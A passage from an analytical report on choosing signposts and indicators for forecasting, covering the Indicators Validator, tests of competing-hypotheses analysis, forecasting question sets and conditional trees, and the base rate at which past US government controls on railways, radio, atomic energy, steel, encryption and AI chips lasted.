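Each branch needs land, so until the Agency chooses, it has to secure the right to land for all the options. Demand for land in the estuary is very high, and without those rights a developer could close off a pathway long before any indicator reached its trigger.

### Do signposts improve decisions?

The evidence comes mostly from histories like these, with no comparison group. We can't observe a similar company that met the oil shock without Shell's scenarios, or a similar city that planned for floods without London's signposts. Dewar drew his advice from RAND's experience of using the method. A controlled test would give similar teams the same plan and the same stream of news, have half of them write signposts first, and compare how soon each team changed the plan.

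The Thames case is stronger evidence than a testimonial because the Agency published its dates in 2012, so anyone can see which ones it changed. The Agency moved those dates because of new climate projections, better estimates of existing water levels and complaints from partners about planning times. Measured sea level rise was close to the 2012 projections, and barrier closures had not clearly increased. The scheduled reviews probably did as much good as the ten indicators, because they made the Agency reconsider the dates.

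Another criticism is that organisations write signposts and then stop watching them. This is plausible because most checks find no change and the people who wrote the plan move on. It is hard to know how often this happens, because few organisations announce that they have stopped. The Agency has kept watching its signposts. It carried out reviews in 2016 and 2021 and published a summary of the next one in August 2026, though the pandemic made it cancel its survey of public attitudes.

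Monitoring also helps little if the people doing it cannot act on what they find. Other organisations and landowners maintain 88 percent of the estuary's fixed defences, and Rosanes reports doubts inside the Agency about whether it can get so many owners to raise the upstream walls. A usable signpost therefore needs a named person to check it, a date for the next check, and a decision that this person, or someone who will listen to them, has the power to make.

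### A company that needs 90 days to switch models

Suppose a company has built its main product on one American AI model and would need 90 days to move to another supplier. Its load-bearing assumption is that the model will stay available. The June order against Anthropic showed how vulnerable that assumption is.

The company's trigger has to come 90 days before a cutoff. Of the public signs before the June order, only the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in February, came that early, and it concerned contract terms. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking ability about two months ahead, and the executive order of June 2 came ten days ahead and pointed away from a cutoff. A company that switched supplier at every sign as weak as the February dispute would switch constantly.

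Shortening the lead time is more promising than searching for an earlier sign. The company could sign a contract with a second supplier now, keep its software working with both models, and send the second one a little real traffic every week. Suppose this costs $300,000 a year and cuts the switch from 90 days to 5, and each day without a working model costs $50,000. If a cutoff is permanent, the preparation saves 85 days, or $4.25 million, so it is worth paying for if the yearly chance of such a cutoff is above about 7 percent. If the government lifts the cutoff after 18 days, as it did in June, the preparation saves only 13 days, or $650,000, and the chance would have to be above 46 percent.

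The company's planners therefore need to estimate the odds of a brief interruption separately from the odds of a lasting rule. They should also check whether the same order could also apply to the second supplier. The staged release of GPT-5.6 began two weeks after the June order, so a second American laboratory might be a poor hedge. No supplier could switch off an open model running on the company's own machines, though it might perform worse.

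## Choosing indicators that separate hypotheses: analysts' matrices and forecasting questions

A company trying to predict whether a cutoff will last needs indicators that would appear if it were going to last and would be missing if it were about to end. People who list indicators from memory rarely produce many of these. Intelligence trainers have tried to correct this with tables of hypotheses and evidence, and forecasting researchers have tried sets of precisely worded questions.

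### The Indicators Validator

Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another veteran of American intelligence, promoted a simple check on such lists, the Indicators Validator. As Pherson Associates describe it, the analyst writes mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table and candidate indicators down the side, then rates how likely each indicator is to appear under each scenario, on a five-point scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". The analyst drops indicators with few "unlikely" ratings, because they would appear under almost any scenario, and moves the most diagnostic ones to the top.

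The three changes in AI policy can happen together, so an analyst who wants exclusive scenarios has to ask something narrower, such as which measure will matter most to American laboratories at the end of 2028. With invented ratings, the table might start like this:

| Indicator | Voluntary testing | Access control | Licensing | State control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials call AI a national security risk | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely |
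| The government hires fifty more model examiners | Likely | Could appear | Highly likely | Could appear |
| Officials demand lists of a model's users by nationality | Unlikely | Highly likely | Could appear | Could appear |
| An agency drafts grounds for refusing a release | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Highly likely | Unlikely |
| The Treasury hires bankers to value a laboratory | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Likely |

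The first two rows have no "unlikely" ratings, so the analyst drops them. To rank the other three, suppose the five ratings stand for probabilities of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. The bankers are seven times as likely under state control as under any other scenario. The grounds for refusal are nine times as likely under licensing as under voluntary testing, but only three times as likely as under access control or state control. The lists of users are three times as likely under access control as under voluntary testing, and 1.8 times as likely as under the other two scenarios. The bankers therefore rank first for picking out one scenario from all the rest, but they are useless for judging whether voluntary testing will give way to licensing, because they are equally unlikely under both.

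Counting the "unlikely" ratings is a rough substitute for comparing them. A fire at a laboratory's headquarters is highly unlikely in all four scenarios, so it would get the highest possible count even though it doesn't help distinguish between them. The ratings are also vague. If "highly unlikely" means 1 percent rather than 10, the grounds for refusal are ninety times as likely under licensing as under voluntary testing, instead of nine.

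Writing the ratings down at least lets other people check them. An early CIA study by Ramsey and Boerner scored eight indicators against seven hypotheses. *Quantified Indicators*, a reader's letter about the study, pointed out that Ramsey and Boerner had attributed limited war's position on a chart to a stand-down of tactical aircraft, although their own scores counted a stand-down as evidence against limited war.

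Pherson Associates list five qualities of a good indicator:

- **Observable:** someone can actually collect it.
- **Valid:** it measures what the analyst thinks it measures.
- **Reliable:** different people looking at the same facts would record the same thing.
- **Stable:** it keeps its meaning over time, so that this year's reading can be compared with last year's.
- **Unique:** it points to one scenario and not to several.

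Many entries in the US Air Force's Cold War list depended on the word "unusual" and would have failed on reliability. Few single indicators are unique, so the firm's examples rely on combinations. Plenty of people cover their windows, but few who aren't making drugs also run exhaust fans in winter and buy acetone by the gallon.

The five qualities do not include lead time. Consultants at Proactive Worldwide (2019) adapted Heuer and Pherson's method for business and had companies score each indicator from 1 to 5 on diagnosticity, observability and timeliness. An indicator gets a 1 for timeliness if it appears less than a week before the event and a 5 if it appears more than six months before. In their sample table, one indicator scores 5, 1 and 5 and another scores 3, 5 and 3. Both add up to 11, but the first depends on information that only a few people have, so a company would probably never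 see it. Multiplying the scores gives 25 and 45, which is a better guide because an indicator nobody can observe is useless, however diagnostic it is.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer's better-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), uses a table similar to the Validator's, but for evidence the analyst already has rather than events that have not happened yet. The analyst lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and rates each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis with the smallest total against it ranks as the most likely. The final step is to name indicators to watch for.

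Heuer ignored supporting evidence because it often fits several hypotheses equally well, and analysts tend to collect it for the one they already believe. Ignoring it can give strange results. Suppose four items strongly support hypothesis A and one counts strongly against it, while hypothesis B has almost no support and one item mildly against it. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, suspect that the rule comes from misapplying Karl Popper's philosophy. One report rarely disproves a claim about what a particular government is doing in the way that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white.

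The scale is also so coarse that analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. In another example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more heavily against hypothesis B. All three give A a total of −5. The first rates each of B's items −2, for a total of −6, and so thinks A more likely. The second gives B −5 and calls a tie. The third, who saves −2 for extreme cases, gives B −3 and thinks B more likely.

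The Validator avoids some of this by having analysts judge how likely an observation would be if a scenario were true. Bayes' rule requires that judgment, whereas "consistent" can mean several things. But neither table has a place for base rates.

### An experiment with fifty analysts

Intelligence agencies taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for years because it seemed sensible. Mandel and colleagues tested it on fifty British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. They randomly assigned half to learn ACH in a half-day course and then use it on a problem. The other half solved the problem however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

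The problem concerned a captured man from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and twelve facts about the man, such as his languages, and how common each of the twelve traits was in each tribe. The right answer follows from Bayes' rule if the traits are treated as independent:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability that the man belongs to it |
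|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

An analyst who combined the twelve facts perfectly but left out the base rates, here the population shares, would have picked Acanda, at about 36 percent, although it is the least likely of the four.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied the analysts' written working from the same experiment. The two papers together give these results:

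| | Used ACH | Used their own methods |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in accuracy and in the size of the sums could easily be chance with 25 people in each group. The neglect of base rates and the result in the last row are harder to dismiss. The last row is the one clear success for ACH. Analysts who used it were much better at recognising which facts were informative, though this didn't lead them to better answers. The improvement in recognising informative facts is mildly encouraging for anyone choosing indicators, because the Validator is meant only to pick out those facts.

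Many of the analysts didn't follow the method they had learned. Only five of the 25 counted only negative evidence, and 24 applied their own scoring inconsistently from one fact to the next. The experiment therefore tested ACH as recently trained people use it, which is what an agency that pays for the training should care about.

### Correcting and averaging

Mandel and colleagues then improved the answers without consulting the analysts again. For example, if an analyst gave the four tribes probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 120, subtracting 5 points from each would bring the total to 100. This cut the average error of the fifty analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging all fifty corrected answers reduced the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61 percent. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging all fifty.

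These gains look less impressive beside some simple alternatives. Giving every tribe 25 percent would have produced an average error of about 13 points, lower than the typical analyst's even after correction. Copying the population shares would have produced an error of about 10 points, nearly as good as averaging the estimates of fifty professionals. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount, because it pulls every estimate towards the middle. But averaging more analysts steadily improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' estimates did contain some real knowledge. Correction and averaging also take little effort, so it makes sense to have three people rate a list of indicators separately before anyone discusses it.

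Other tests of ACH have also been unfavorable. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability and found that ACH did not make their probability judgments more coherent. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues) taught 191 law students either ACH or general facts about bias, and the two groups reached similar views of a suspect's guilt. Experiments published in 2024 raised doubts about the table's layout and the bias it is meant to correct. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone than people who saw them in columns, the layout Heuer recommended. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides anyway, and only about a fifth relied on supporting evidence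 alone.

Defenders of ACH argue that real problems are messier than the tribes problem, with missing evidence and deliberate deception. Mandel and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should work on a hard one. Defenders also say that ACH is for ranking hypotheses, not for producing probabilities, but Mandel and colleagues checked the rankings too and found no significant difference between the groups. Trainers often say that agencies can't leave analysts to their intuition, but the analysts who relied on intuition did no worse. Heuer thought ACH especially useful for groups, because a shared table shows colleagues exactly where they disagree. According to Dhami and colleagues, there is little evidence for this yet.

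A stronger defence of ACH is that the experiment gave everyone the four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether the method helps people think of one they would have missed. Israeli analysts in 1973 needed that help, since nobody had listed a limited war across the canal. It makes sense to keep writing down rival hypotheses but drop the rule for adding up the scores. None of these experiments tested the Validator, so the case for using it to sort indicators rests on the logic of the likelihood ratio and the one encouraging result about recognising useful facts.

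### Question sets

In Foreign Affairs in 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a political scientist known for running forecasting tournaments, proposed writing clusters of short-term questions whose answers would show early on which scenario was unfolding. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes their complaint that scenarios "often provide too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", whereas forecasts of single events are too narrow. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* takes their proposal as a starting point.

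Scoblic and Tetlock require each question to pass what they call the clairvoyance test, meaning that a person who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails because people disagree about what counts as a threat. They suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023 as a question for a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050. They wanted the questions in a cluster to be varied so that one unimportant development could not skew the whole set.

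Forecasting the indicators also gives analysts earlier warning. An analyst with an ordinary warning list has to wait for the event, but if good forecasters raise its probability from 10 to 20 percent, the analyst has something to act on before it happens. Forecasters also tend to do better on questions about the near future. *Long range subjective probability (2016)* notes that in Tetlock's earlier research accuracy fell the further ahead experts looked, though his data could not show that forecasting beyond three to five years is futile.

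The growth question shows that a clear and relevant question can still have an answer that everybody expects. China's economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023, so the answer was no. But growth above 10 percent was very unlikely even for a country on its way to dominance, so the answer should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

### Foretell

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried the idea in a project called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) began with three scenarios for 2025 that differed in the level of US-China tension and in how well the AI industry was doing. They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension, and chose statistics to represent each one. About a thousand registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, could then forecast those statistics.

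Page and colleagues wanted to know where the forecasters expected a break with the past, so they calculated a trend departure:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

The crowd forecast $505 billion in trade between the United States and China for 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 in the direction of more tension. The departures for the three other tension statistics were 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace, and the average of all four was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth would have raised the average to 0.8.

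They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. They did not add up the predictors into a score for each scenario because they thought that would magnify errors, and they were right to be careful. The largest departure by far, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, which they had counted as a sign of the scenario in which tension falls. Averaging all the predictors would have ranked that scenario first because of this one number. But the forecasts date from the first year of the pandemic, when remote work would have surged in any of the three scenarios.

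The trade question had the opposite problem. American goods trade with China in 2021 was about $657 billion, close to the old trend and far above the crowd's forecast. Anyone relying on trade would have concluded that tension was easing, but in October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Page and colleagues had warned of this gap between what people can measure and what they want to know. Trade is easy to measure, but companies can keep buying and selling while relations between their governments worsen.

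### Conditional trees

Question writers usually choose what to ask by instinct. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure which questions are worth asking. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) chose as their ultimate question whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

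Each interview took about an hour. The participant first gave a probability for the ultimate question, then named an event, typically by 2030, that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The participant gave a new probability assuming the event had happened, then repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a tree in which each branch is an event and each end point is a revised forecast. Staff turned the suggested events into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer.

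The researchers then calculated each question's value of information, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. If U is the ultimate event and C is the indicator, the formula is:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far a probability has moved, from *p* to *q*. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory:

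D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose an analyst gives licensing a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and is considering two indicators. The first is fairly likely to appear and moderately informative. The second would be highly informative, but the analyst doubts it will appear.

| | Moderate indicator | Bombshell |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it appears | 20% | 1% |
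| Probability of licensing if it does | 30% | 80% |
| Probability of licensing if it doesn't | 5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio if it appears | 3.9 | 36 |
| Value of information | 0.064 bits | 0.020 bits |

For the moderate indicator, D is 0.222 if it appears and 0.024 if it doesn't, so its value is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits. No indicator can be worth more than the uncertainty in the original forecast, which is 0.469 bits at 10 percent. On average, the moderate indicator should therefore remove about 14 percent of that uncertainty, and the bombshell about 4 percent. The bombshell is far more diagnostic if it happens, but it almost certainly won't, and its absence barely changes the forecast. The moderate indicator is the better choice for an analyst with time to watch only one. The bombshell can stay on the list without extra monitoring if it would be front-page news anyway.

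The formula needs only three estimates from the forecaster, since the probability of licensing without the indicator follows from them. It also reveals some inconsistent estimates. If licensing has a 10 percent chance and an indicator has a 20 percent chance, the probability of licensing given the indicator can't be above 50 percent, because the two events would then happen together more often than licensing happens at all. McCaslin and colleagues built this check into their survey and had forecasters revise answers that failed it.

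### How the questions compared

Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. Among questions that would resolve later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

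The comparison somewhat favors the new questions, because users of forecasting sites pick questions that interest them, and nobody wrote the popular ones to shed light on extinction. Even the best new question, about AI causing many deaths and governments failing to respond, removed only about 6 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3 percent for the best popular one.

The ratings also varied widely between people. Among the questions for 2030, both the superforecasters and a separate group of worried experts gave their highest score to one about AI systems depriving large numbers of people of basic rights, for example by freezing the assets of 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year. One very enthusiastic rater had pushed up its average. Every question had at least one rater who thought the answer would tell them almost nothing. The researchers asked colleagues who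 knew the experts well to guess which questions the experts would value, and the guesses were poor. A question picked at random from the low-scoring half came second with the experts for 2030. Someone choosing indicators for a minister or a board should therefore ask the minister or board members what would change their minds rather than guess.

Trees can also show where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests filling in another person's tree with one's own probabilities, which shows whether the disagreement is about how likely the events are or about what those events would imply.

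A high value of information means that forecasters expect an event to change their minds, not that the event predicts the outcome. A group with a mistaken theory of how the world works will choose questions that seem informative under that theory. For extinction, there are no past cases to correct this error, and the first of the questions won't resolve until 2030. The public can forecast four of them in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that stays open until 2100. An analyst's estimates about licensing are easier to check, because earlier controls on other industries can at least show whether the estimates are plausible.

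Precise questions about AI policy can also fail to detect the change they were written to detect. "Will a US agency publish a rule by June 30, 2027 that allows it to refuse the release of an AI model?" passes the clairvoyance test, and anyone could settle it by checking the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. But officials held back GPT-5.6 without such a rule, so the answer could be no for years while companies asked permission for every launch. An analyst could add a question about behaviour, such as whether at least two developers will publicly say that they delayed a launch at the government's request. This question is harder to settle because companies may keep quiet, but it would detect the de facto licensing that the first one misses.

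## How long earlier government controls on industry and technology lasted

The worked examples so far have used an invented prior of 10 percent for the chance that a government measure grows into a lasting regime. Earlier controls on other industries can supply a better starting point. The reference class (set of comparable past cases) used here contains seven American controls from five episodes, the earliest in 1917 and the latest in 2025.

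### Railways and radio in the First World War

In late 1917 war traffic overwhelmed the American railways, and at the end of December President Wilson took them over. An army funding act passed sixteen months earlier, in August 1916, had given the president the power to take control of transport systems in time of war.

The U.S. Congress (1918) then passed the Federal Control Act, which promised railway owners up to their average operating income from the three years to June 1917 and gave the government $500 million to run the railways. Section 14 required federal control to end within 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. Section 16 described the Act as "emergency legislation" that set no future policy on owning or regulating railways.

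William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary who ran the railways, thought the Act's 21-month limit was too short to plan improvements to the whole system. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* describes his failed campaign for a five-year extension. Congress spent 1919 on bills to return the lines, and their owners got them back on March 1, 1920, after what Martorelli (2024) calls a reasonably successful but controversial experiment of 26 months. The 21-month period had not started, because the Senate had not ratified the Treaty of Versailles, so the deadline showed what Congress intended but did not cause the control to end.

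The federal government kept some power over the railways. Claussen notes in an encyclopedia entry that they went back to private management under the supervision of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The *Transportation Act of 1920* also preserved the president's power to take them over in another war.

The government took over radio even sooner. On April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war, Wilson issued *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), which relied on a 1912 radio law. The Navy, which had 55 stations, took over 59 commercial ones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The Navy operated all American radio except Army field communications for almost 35 months.

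Navy officials had wanted government control of radio for years. The website Early Radio History describes an officer named Bradford urging it in 1902. An observer who treated such requests as a warning would have been on alert for fifteen years. The 1912 law was a better sign because it showed what the president could do in wartime, but it didn't indicate when he would do it. After the war, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels failed to secure a permanent government monopoly, and attention turned to creating an American-controlled company. The Radio Corporation of America bought the American Marconi company's assets in 1919, and the Navy returned the commercial stations on February 29, 1920 (WCCARA's *1920*), one day before the railways returned to private control.

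### Atomic energy

The atomic bombs of August 1945 started about ten months of public argument in Congress over who should control the technology. Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave the government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material. *Nuclear Power*, a Michigan Law Review article, describes this as a planned monopoly. The government would own all special nuclear material, including any that did not yet exist. The Army's wartime programme passed to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

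The bills before Congress were an obvious warning sign, but so, less obviously, was the government's existing ownership of the atomic factories, the material and most of the secrets. Because there was no private atomic industry to take over, the law only had to prevent one from forming.

The monopoly in its original form lasted eight years. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 made extreme secrecy pointless, and that Republicans, by then the majority on the responsible committee, had always favoured private ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first made commercial nuclear power possible, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. Licensed companies could now build and own reactors, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel as well.

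Atomic energy licensing has now lasted 72 years, and the NRC's *Governing Legislation* records that Congress last amended the Atomic Energy Act in 2024. Atomic energy therefore counts as a lasting control, though only the licensing lasted.

### The steel seizure

In November 1951, during the Korean War, American steelworkers began seeking a new contract. The steel companies wanted the government to approve steep price rises to pay for it, but officials cut the request back and the talks stalled, according to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*. On April 4, 1952, the union gave notice that it would strike on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills.

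An observer therefore had five months' notice of a labour dispute and four days' notice of a strike, but neither showed that Truman would respond by seizing the mills. He relied on no specific statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2, 55 days after the order, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman returned the mills at once and the union struck, according to Constituting America's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

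The missing statute looks like a decisive weakness only in hindsight. According to Korman, nobody really expected Truman to lose *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* before a Court made up largely of his friends and former political allies.

### Encryption exports and the Clipper chip

For much of the late twentieth century, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Cryptographic products were on the Munitions List, which the State Department administered under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). An American company needed a licence to sell them abroad.

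In 1993 the Clinton administration added a scheme for the domestic market, in which the government would supply an encryption chip for telephones, known as Clipper. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Adoption was voluntary, and most companies did not use the chip. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy failed, notes that the FBI had argued for banning cryptography that did not meet the government's standard, but no ban followed.

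To make the voluntary idea more attractive, the administration then eased export controls on commercial products with a key recovery feature, a way for someone else to obtain the key. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, officials retreated from this policy in 1998 and announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption of any strength to most users after a technical review. The new regulations came out in January 2000.

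This reversal was easier to foresee than the others. Software companies and privacy groups had lobbied for years, and five congressional committees worked on a bill to loosen the controls (Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*). The administration opposed the bill but gave up much of the policy before Congress could pass it. So a committee vote can be a good sign of change even if the bill never becomes law.

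Export controls on encryption have never fully ended. The regulations still include a product category for encryption, and a November 2026 export rule applies to some items in it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most recent case, and the only one about AI, is the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, published it on January 15, 2025. The rule required licences for exports of advanced chips around the world and added the first American control on the weights of the most advanced models. It was likely vulnerable from the start, because BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply and Biden had only five days left in office.

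Two days before that period ended, the new administration dropped the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that enforcement officers had instructions not to apply it.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force despite the press release. It also found that the blanket policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

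BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, including the control on model weights. It kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an earlier restriction on foreign-made chips, and it imposed new chip licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The rule thus remained formally in place for 22 months but lasted only four in practice. A count of regulations would have included the first American control on model weights for a year and a half after officials stopped enforcing it.

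### Two lasting controls out of seven

The table shows which conditions of the test of consolidation (coverage, a published rule, staff and survival) each control failed.

| Control | Conditions it failed | How long the original form lasted | What ended or loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | All four | 55 days | Supreme Court ruling |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Survival | 4 months | New administration |
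| Railways, 1917 | None | 26 months | Congress, after the war |
| Radio, 1917 | Survival | 35 months | End of the war, no support for a monopoly |
| Clipper and key recovery, 1993 | Coverage, survival | About 6 years, never compulsory | Weak demand and industry pressure |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | None | 8 years | Congress replaced the monopoly with licensing |
| Encryption exports, 1976 | None | About 24 years | Industry pressure, with some controls remaining |

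The railways are a problem for the test. In June 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the government's power to set rates on the lines it controlled, in a case brought by North Dakota. Government control of the railways then met all four conditions, yet it ended nine months later. The test should also include a check for an expiry date, because a law with an end date is not a lasting rule, even if courts uphold it.

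With that correction, atomic energy and encryption exports are the only lasting controls. Two out of seven gives a prior of 29 percent, or odds of 2 to 5. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it to about 62 percent, twice the result from the invented prior.

Seven cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If an analyst starts by assuming that any rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and treats the cases as independent, the standard calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives an estimate of 3 out of 9, or 33 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 11 and 60 percent.

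With only seven cases, even a sign that correctly picked out the two survivors could have done so by chance. Every control that ended had a weakness visible at the start: a deadline, a power that applied only in wartime, no statute, voluntary compliance, or a president about to leave. But these are five different weaknesses, identified in hindsight.

### What the count leaves out

These seven cases are the ones that lawyers and historians write about, not a random sample, and a dramatic reversal is more memorable than a control that stays in place. The table omits, for example, the requirement that manufacturers show a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress imposed it in 1938, a year after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The requirement has lasted 88 years and is probably a closer parallel to licensing AI models than any case in the table.

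Including other omitted cases would lower the rate. Presidents seized many factories, mines and transport lines during the Second World War and later returned them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated* describes these wartime takeovers and the government's stakes in banks and carmakers after 2008 as temporary measures that officials meant to unwind. It contrasts them with the equity stakes the government took in 2025 without an emergency, which are too recent to count.

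A larger gap is that the table includes only cases in which the government acted, so it leaves out alarms that led to no controls. In the 1970s, for example, scientists worried that splicing genes might create dangerous organisms. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the work, but none passed. Laboratories with federal funding had to follow official guidelines, but private companies did not.

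The 29 percent applies to whether a measure already in force will last, such as an order that has cut off a model's users, because alarms that led to nothing are not comparable to such a measure. For a control the government has not imposed, such as compulsory licensing, an analyst estimating whether an alarm will lead to lasting control has to multiply the 29 percent by the chance that the government acts at all. If it acts after one alarm in three, which is only a guess, the prior falls to about 10 percent.

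War may also make a difference. None of the three controls imposed during a war lasted, while two of the four imposed in peacetime did. That could easily be luck, since both survivors would fall among the four peacetime cases 29 percent of the time if war made no difference. But an effect of war is plausible, because the reason for a wartime control usually disappears when the fighting stops. Officials' worry that AI models can find ways into other people's computers won't end with a treaty on a known date.

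AI models are more like encryption than like railways or uranium. Private companies developed both, people can copy both, and foreign competitors offer substitutes. If the comparison holds, controls on AI should loosen as foreign products improve. But an access rule for AI would be easier to enforce, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes, which a seller of encryption software could not do. Atomic energy is less like AI, because the government had built that industry before it wrote the law. To be in the same position with AI, the government would have to buy or seize private laboratories, or build its own.

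### How the prior moves

With so few cases, changing one of them can move the base rate by twelve percentage points.

| Change to the list | Lasting controls | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Drop atomic energy | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Drop the AI Diffusion Rule | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Treat railways and radio as one case | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Also treat Clipper as part of the encryption controls | 2 of 5 | 40% |
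| Add the Affiliates Rule of 2025 | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Add the chip controls of 2022 | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Add drug approval | 3 of 8 | 38% |

There is a good argument for counting the railways and radio as one case. The same president took over both because of the same war, and the government gave them up within a day of each other, so they are not really independent evidence.

The two export rules that could join the list differ in how long they have lasted. The Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions to the affiliates of certain foreign companies that were already on government lists. BIS published it in September 2025 and suspended it about six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. The controls on selling advanced chips to China date from October 2022 and remained in place after the change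 of president. BIS has expanded them, "albeit in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster, and the November 2026 rule extends them to chips for foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

These chip controls make the end of the Diffusion Rule look less like a clean reversal, because officials dropped one ambitious version of the policy but kept the policy itself. The base rate for a particular rule surviving will therefore be lower than the base rate for the government continuing to control the same thing.

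The list also suggests different priors for whether each of the three changes in AI policy will last. For access control, the encryption and chip controls lasted and the Diffusion Rule did not, so a prior of 30 to 40 percent seems reasonable for a measure already in force. The prior for state control should be lower, because the government took over existing private businesses three times in this list and gave them all back within three years. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record gives 1 in 5, or 20 percent, and including the seizures of the Second World War would lower it further.

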